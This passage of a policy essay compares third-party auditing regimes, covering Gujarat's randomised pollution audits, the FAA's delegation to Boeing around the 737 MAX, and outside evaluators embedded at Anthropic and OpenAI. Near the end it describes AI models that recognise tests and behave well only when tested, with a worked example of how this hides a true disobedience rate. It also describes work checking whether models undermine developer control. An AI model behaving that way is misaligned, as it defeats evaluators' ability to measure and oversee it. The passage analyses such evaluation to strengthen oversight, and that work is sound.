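Under the reform, the economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average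 at 45,000.

Each visit had a one in five chance of being repeated. If those chances were independent, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits had about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding a repeat on all of them. In the second year, an auditor with ten plants who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter would lose 175,000 rupees, or about $3,500. A plant that wanted a false report would therefore have to offer a larger bribe.

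Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The economists could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the solid and liquid specks in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings exceeded it, while the colleges found that 59% did.

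| Particulate reading, old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 112.5 and 150 milligrams. The colleges' repeat readings did not cluster there, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass or the government had set the limit to suit them. The difference suggests false reporting. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit cost an auditor less than measuring a clean plant.

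Plants knew when the auditor was coming, and some may have run their filters only for the visit, so false reporting by auditors may not account for the whole gap. But plants in both groups had advance notice, so it can't explain why the gap shrank under the reform.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the old system than in the colleges' measurements. Under the reform, the gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. It disappeared for air pollutants and fell from 27 points to 11 for water pollutants. Auditors under the reform still shaded some of their numbers. They reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where 14% of the repeat readings fell.

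In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old system and the reform at the same time. The economists compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the reform, which means the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Better auditors don't help with plants that file no audit. Around 30% of plants filed none in a given year, although the board could close them for it. The economists found signs that the plants that didn't file under the old system included especially dirty ones.

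### Four changes at once

The lottery determined only whether a plant got the whole package of changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It can't separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays, and neither could the study of Standard & Poor's. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

There is weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the repeat readings. When the bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but every auditor in the reform became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Under the old system, audit firms also reported more accurately if the colleges had recently repeated readings at one of their plants,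 which suggests that the fear of a repeat has some effect by itself.

The comparison within audit firms also counts against the idea that auditors did better work simply because they had more money. The extra income would have helped a firm at every plant it audited, including those under the old system.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe the auditor it has to accept. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency will still win business, even if some readings are repeated. If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, auditors will skimp on the work, whoever assigns them. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on economic reasoning, not on the lottery.

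Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012, and the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after the High Court agreed. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by the research centre that helped run the study, said the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were reading through the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were feasible.

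The economists' argument implies that the reduced version leaves room for bribery, and the experiment gives no estimate of how well that version works. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the allocation of authority and in transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

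### Less pollution, but little more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the economists had pollution measured again in both groups. Emissions at the reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's later summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result sound broader than it was.

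A few very dirty plants under the old system also raise the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though those plants' records suggest that the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution can fall without more plants meeting the limit, as the figures for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, illustrate. Among plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, the average was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. Water pollutants fell by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, which for this measure would be about 61 milligrams per litre. That would bring the average plant down to 130, still more than four times the limit.

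The reductions came almost entirely from the top fifth or so of the pollution range, which matches how the board used its powers. It could close a plant or have its utilities cut off, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected about one in ten of these plants. The board gave a closure notice or ordered a disconnection in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit.

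So plants seem to have responded to the pollution level at which the board imposed severe penalties, which was several times the legal limit. The evidence is indirect, because the penalty figures come from the board's own inspections and do not show that the board punished any plant based on the new audits.

### Twice as many inspections

The same economists tested the board's inspections in a second experiment that ran alongside the first. They and the board doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The board had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing where to send its staff. According to J-PAL, the group with extra inspections had 481 plants and the comparison group had 479.

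Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 working paper on the experiment, the economists reported that the board was more than twice as likely to cite plants in the first group for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters there or to impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra visits mostly found moderate violations, which the board seldom punished severely.

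The economists attribute this to the board already being fairly good at choosing which plants to inspect. Half the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Inspections that the board chose found more extreme violators than the random ones. The economists estimate that these inspections also reduced pollution by three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

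To see how a gap that large can arise, suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and that only those ten clean up after an inspection. If the board inspects 20 plants at random, it will reach two of the ten on average. It might reach six if it knows roughly which plants they are.

The threefold estimate comes from a model of how the board picks plants and how plants respond, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra inspections achieved little. According to the model, the board chose plants much better than a lottery would have, but its information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring would reduce emissions.

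### Rules for looking and rules for acting

Assigning auditors at random worked because it broke a commercial tie that was corrupting their reports. In the other experiment, the economists assigned inspections at random, which mostly wasted effort because the board could not use what it knew about the plants.

The audit reform made measurements more accurate without changing the board's powers, and pollution fell. Extra inspections, without better information about where to direct them, changed little. Accurate audits probably worked because they made the board's existing powers more threatening, so these results don't mean that measurement matters more than control.

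The inspection study is mainly relevant to how AI evaluators should use limited testing time. Requiring the same tests of every model every quarter would resemble the random inspections. Evaluators would probably find more if they could also investigate whatever looked suspicious.

The study gives little support for letting a developer decide whether a result reaches the developer's own threshold. The regulator's discretion over whom to inspect proved valuable, but the regulator did not profit from pollution. Its discretion over penalties looks less useful, since its leniency towards moderate violations probably explains why honest audits barely raised compliance. An AI developer would likewise respond more to the score at which someone had stopped a release than to the score in the written rule.

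A later experiment in Surat suggests that fixed rules can work better than case-by-case enforcement when emissions are measured continuously. It covered 344 factories that already had devices sending live readings of their particulate emissions. Half of them, chosen at random, joined a market in which a plant must hold permits for what it emits. J-PAL reports that these factories cut emissions by 20 to 30% relative to those under ordinary enforcement. Both groups had the devices, so the readings alone cannot explain the difference. But a market also shifts cuts to the plants that can make them most cheaply, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of replacing discretion with fixed rules.

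### Few developers and no agreed instrument

Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, so a plant could not easily predict who would audit it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and few organisations can test their models. With four evaluators in a lottery, a developer would draw its favourite a quarter of the time and would soon know all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's business. AI evaluators must do this too, but a longer assignment gives the two sides more time to grow close.

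There are also too few AI companies to run the same experiment on them. Even with hundreds of plants, the estimated effect on emissions was only about twice its standard error, so a trial with six developers would be unlikely to detect an effect.

A clearinghouse that assigned AI auditors and paid them a set fee, as some reformers propose, would reproduce two of Gujarat's four changes. It would still need something like the colleges' repeat measurements, which are harder to copy than the payment arrangement. The colleges and the auditors measured a physical quantity with the same technology and standard procedures, whereas AI evaluators have no such agreed procedures.

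A bonus for matching the repeat test could then penalise an evaluator who found a dangerous ability that the second tester missed. It would be safer to pay evaluators when a second tester can reproduce their result by following the same method. That would discourage invented scores, but it would not reward anyone for trying harder.

AI has an advantage here because a developer can store a model and let a second tester examine exactly the same one. In Gujarat, the smoke that the auditor had measured was gone by the time the colleges arrived. Automated tests are also easy to rerun, though weeks of specialist testing are not. The economists tentatively estimate that the whole Gujarat reform, including some new pollution equipment, cost about $1,300 per plant.

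Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, which gave the dirtiest plants a reason to care about an honest report. An AI developer has a similar reason only if somebody outside the company can act on the finding. Timing matters more for AI, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. A factory pollutes every day, so a regulator that misses a violation in one season can catch it in the next.

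## Boeing: a regulator delegates testing and keeps the production limit

Gujarat's regulator stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, lets aircraft makers' employees make many of its safety findings, but it has kept the power to ground aircraft, refuse certificates and limit production.

A new design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the safety rules. The maker needs a production certificate to build copies, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which began in 2009, Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. An FAA (2026) announcement describes their unit as an independent group within the company, but Boeing pays its members.

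*FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, says the programme was meant to standardise oversight and ease the FAA's workload. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone involves more than 6,800 processes. The FAA also delegates work because the engineers who understand a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 delegated employees.

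### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. This was meant to make the aircraft handle like the older model, so pilots could switch to it without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

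In the first design, MCAS activated only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, raising the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees and dropping the g-force condition. From then on, one faulty angle sensor could set off a movement four times as large.

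Boeing's rating of the danger determined whether MCAS could rely on one sensor. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had used that response time, it could not have justified relying on one sensor.

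Boeing's tests also left out most of the alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Its engineers assumed that pilots would correct each activation in turn, so they treated repeated activations as no worse than one.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what MCAS did in service. On 28 October 2018 a bad sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control only after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them which switches to use. The captain did not record that remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, on the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

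### What the FAA knew

Boeing never sent the FAA a revised safety assessment for the 2016 redesign. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the group that set pilot training later told investigators they had not known. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked that group to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS still activated only in extreme manoeuvres.

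In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. Under the new programme, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

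The FAA's own staff were under pressure too. FAA managers overruled agency engineers who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so. Delegation can't explain that delay, because the FAA had made the estimate itself and had full control over whether the plane flew.

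The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary had defended delegation that January as a sound part of the system, and the committee concedes that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had followed the rules. If so, the rules let a company quadruple a system's power without the regulator's engineers reviewing it again.

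### What delegation lost

Delegating work made it hard for the FAA to tell which findings mattered. The agency tried to keep the riskiest work and delegate the rest, which is sensible when staff are scarce, but it judged the risk largely from Boeing's descriptions. MCAS looked like a minor addition to an existing system, so the FAA delegated its safety assessment and then had little chance of learning that the description was out of date.

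Hiring 10,000 people would have been slow, and many would have had to come from the manufacturers. Outsiders would still have needed Boeing's engineers to explain the software. It would have been cheaper to require Boeing to report every change to a system that could move the aircraft's controls, and to have FAA engineers recheck the assumptions. Most of the case for MCAS relied on one wrong assumption, that pilots would respond within four seconds.

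### The 2020 Act

Congress took roughly that course in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, including ones that act without a pilot's command, and keep that information current. The FAA may not delegate findings on new safety-critical features until it has checked the underlying assumptions, including those about how pilots will respond. It also individually approves the employees who do its delegated work at large manufacturers and can fine companies whose managers interfere with them.

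The FAA certified the next model, the 737 MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade. According to the agency's statement (FAA, 2026), it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It took back a great deal of measurement but did not end delegation. A problem with the engines' anti-ice system caused part of the long wait, so the wait is a poor measure of how much delay the extra checking caused. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA's approval of the larger MAX 10 in October also triggered safety requirements for MAX aircraft already in service.

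The protection of delegated employees has been less consistent. The inspector general found in 2024 that the FAA had not required Boeing to supply enough detail about allegations of undue pressure. FAA managers had initiated a request to widen the Boeing unit's powers without knowing that the agency was investigating such allegations. Boeing has since given delegated employees a separate reporting line. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* reports that a growing share of these employees say they can work without interference, but gives no figures.

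### A limit of 38 a month

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug and never put them back, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness's account of the final accident report.

The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so the FAA itself issued the certificate for this aircraft, which Boeing delivered in October 2023. An interior panel covered the place where the bolts should have been, so a final check by an outsider was of little use for catching the defect.

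Later that month the FAA told Boeing that it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production or any new production line until the company had fixed its quality problems. That capped output at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had built as many as 52 a month in 2018, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

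Three days after the blowout, about 35 FAA staff began a six-week audit of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the 737's fuselage. They gave 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one to two weeks, and alleged 97 breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit. The FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in the three years before the blowout without resolving the company's production problems. The inspector general found that inspectors relied largely on their own experience to choose what to examine, and seldom visited outside the first weekday shift. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts at its 787 factory produced the most rework, but inspectors assessing the risks there had not asked for it.

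### Six measures, collected by Boeing

In May 2024 Boeing gave the FAA a recovery plan with six measures of production health. Boeing collects the data, and the FAA's head at the time said the agency could monitor the measures in real time, Airways Magazine reported. Any of the measures could improve without production itself getting better.

| What Boeing counts | How it could improve without better work |
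|---|---|
| Share of employees proficient in core skills | Assessors pass people more easily |
| Hours spent fixing faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts shops | Staff leave repairs unrecorded |
| Parts missing each day | The factory accepts poorer parts |
| Hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly | Staff leave repairs unrecorded |
| Unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves final assembly | Workers sign jobs off early |
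| Defects found per aircraft shortly before delivery | Inspectors look less hard |

Boeing could find no record of who had removed the door plug, so unrecorded work is a real danger. The company now randomly audits documented removals, but those audits alone would not reveal an undocumented one. Leeson's account 88888 was similarly hidden from anyone who relied on the reports sent to London.

The FAA does have other evidence. Its inspectors watch critical assembly work, and employees can report problems. In a Boeing survey from May 2024, only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards under schedule pressure. Boeing gave the FAA this embarrassing figure with its plan. The figure also shows that a cap on output does not by itself remove the pressure to hurry.

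### From 38 to 42 and beyond

No published formula tied the six measures to the production limit, and the FAA's head said there was "no goal, no timeline" for the plan. Boeing did most of the routine measuring, while the FAA checked that work, judged the results and decided when to relax the limit. Without a set formula, the FAA could consider anything it learned on the factory floor, but outsiders could not tell how good the figures had to be.

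The Associated Press (2025) reported that the FAA raised the cap to 42 a month on 17 October 2025, after what the agency called extensive reviews of Boeing's production lines. If a 737 MAX sells for about $50 million, four more a month would bring Boeing about $2.4 billion a year in revenue.

The FAA was meanwhile testing whether to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch production. After eight months, the agency reported comparable quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it gave the job back to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

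Taking turns was a good idea because it let the FAA compare the company's judgement with its own on similar aircraft, although everybody knew whose week it was. Eight months was also too short to reveal much about rare defects. At 42 aircraft a month, that period covers 336 aircraft, and a defect present in one aircraft in 1,000 would be absent from all of them about 71% of the time. An FAA certificate had not prevented the blowout, so matching the FAA at this stage is a modest standard.

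In May 2026 Boeing passed an FAA review for a rate of 47 planes a month. AviationPros reported that the company had tested its system at that rate before the final review began. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA expects Boeing MAX 7 to be certified this summer*, quoted the agency's new head, Bryan Bedford, as supporting Boeing's decision to speed up and adding that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful". That is an awkward aim for the person who controls Boeing's production limit, even if Bedford may be right about the country's interest.

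By late 2026 Boeing could not make full use of the permission. It made 367 deliveries of the 737 in the first nine months of the year, or about 41 a month, and its chief executive said that proving it could steadily build 47 a month would take into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). Slow wing production was one cause. Boeing plans to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027, partly with a new line in Everett, Washington. The FAA has added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate, but Boeing must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (23 November 2026).

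That same month the inspector general opened another audit, this time of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

### Why the cap was enforceable

Aircraft are easy to count because each has a serial number, engines from another company and an airline waiting for it. Boeing could not hide an extra ten a month by leaving them out of a report, so the FAA hardly needed Boeing's data to check whether the company was obeying the production limit. The FAA did depend on that data to decide what the limit should be.

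The FAA could also make exceeding the production limit pointless by withholding airworthiness certificates. An airline cannot fly an aircraft without one, and it pays much of the price on delivery. Until September 2025, the FAA issued all of these certificates for the MAX itself. Boeing's employees now sign them again, but the FAA can take the job back, as it did in 2019, or refuse to certify a new production line.

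The cap's benefit is harder to judge. Boeing was building fewer aircraft than the cap allowed in mid-2024, and by late 2026 its own factories were again limiting output, so the cap constrained production for only part of the period. Boeing reports that defects in 737 fuselage assembly are down by an average of 40% compared with 2025. More inspectors, new training and fear of another accident could also have produced that improvement, and there is no similar manufacturer without a cap to compare Boeing with.

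AI developers resemble Boeing more in testing than in control. Their staff know the systems best, and a developer that changes a model after outside testing can leave the testers with an obsolete assessment, as Boeing left the FAA's engineers with an old description of MCAS. A limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to enforce than a limit on 737 production, because capability does not come in countable units. A developer can also use an unreleased model internally, including to build the next one, whereas an undelivered 737 earns Boeing little and carries no passengers.

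## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

People outside an AI company can see the models it releases, but not how much an unreleased model is helping to build the next one. In August 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, investigate this from inside the company. METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided what METR could see, what evidence it could publish and what to do about the findings.

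### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores.

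Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

The interval covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

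Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on evidence that METR could not publish, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on vaguer tasks may have sped up less.

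METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, although it thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. On that guess, AI would have added 0.8 if the pace rose from 1 to 2, and 0.24 if it rose only to 1.3. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. That was sensible, because someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run that tests it.

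### Just under two

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research at a twofold speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

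In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). She did not present this as METR's official finding.

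The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would hardly matter to anyone estimating the danger, but a policy can attach consequences to it. If METR's confidence interval is treated as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the growth in benchmark scores had passed 2. METR's other assumptions add further uncertainty. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, much depends on who makes the judgement, and at Anthropic that is the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

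METR published its review 113 days after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its former pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

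Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument has some merit, because evidence about what speeds up AI research can also help others speed it up, and METR's main worry was acceleration. But McCandlish is one of the two executives who judge whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds, so he was defending limits on evidence that outsiders could use to question his own decisions.

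METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". For example, it found that no shortage of data, computing power or anything else seemed to be holding Anthropic back, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. The finding is important for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case for concern than it could publish. METR was more cautious, noting that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

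Redaction affected METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* less. The report assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from a few cases marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since anyone who measures the speed of research has to look at the company's most valuable methods.

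An evaluator's right to disclose redactions lets readers learn that they have not seen everything, but it does not let anyone else check the evaluator's reasoning. A second evaluator or a government body could do that if it had access to the full report and was bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

### What an evaluator needs to see

METR had plenty of information about Anthropic's models but did not use the unreleased ones. Outside testers have more often had the opposite, a model to question and little information about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats access to the model and information about it as separate matters, along with the time allowed. It describes three levels:

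- **Black-box access:** evaluators send requests and read the answers, with minimal information about the model.
- **Grey-box access:** they see part of what lies behind the answers and receive substantial information.
- **White-box access:** they can examine the model's internal workings and receive comprehensive information.

An evaluator's access limits how much assurance it can honestly offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking. The top two are not yet achievable, so METR's assessment could have reached the second at most. METR worked for 11 weeks from material that Anthropic supplied, and it had no sure way to discover any record that Anthropic chose not to mention.

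Deeper access matters more now that some models can recognise a test, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass many of them and still behave badly in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected how they behaved.

Suppose a model disobeys its instructions in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always obeys in those. In 1,000 tests it will disobey about five times, so its measured rate is about 0.5%. Running more tests will not correct this. If the evaluators can read the model's written reasoning, they may be able to set aside the 900 runs in which it mentions being tested. They would then find about five failures in the remaining 100, which matches the true rate of 5%.

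This works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. If it doesn't, evaluators have to look at the model's internal activity, or at records of the real work it does inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. An outsider with black-box access can't see either of these.

Access still has to produce something other people can use, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's main judgement about Anthropic from the published material.

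### Embedded at Anthropic, on trial at OpenAI

The evaluators Amodei promised in September would stay inside a company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced the first team, from METR. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can still require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

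OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower and gives each of four organisations a separate task.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

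The fourth organisation, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in detail and says that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
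| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal data and interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and remarks by staff that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
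| What the evaluator can still disclose | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refusals to confirm remarks limited its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo can publish a remark by OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents Apollo from reporting a rumour as fact, but OpenAI controls access to many of the records that could prove a remark true. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo might need OpenAI's records to verify it. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

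The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and leaving these models out can change an evaluator's findings. In METR's figures from Anthropic, the estimated acceleration rose once METR included recent unreleased models.

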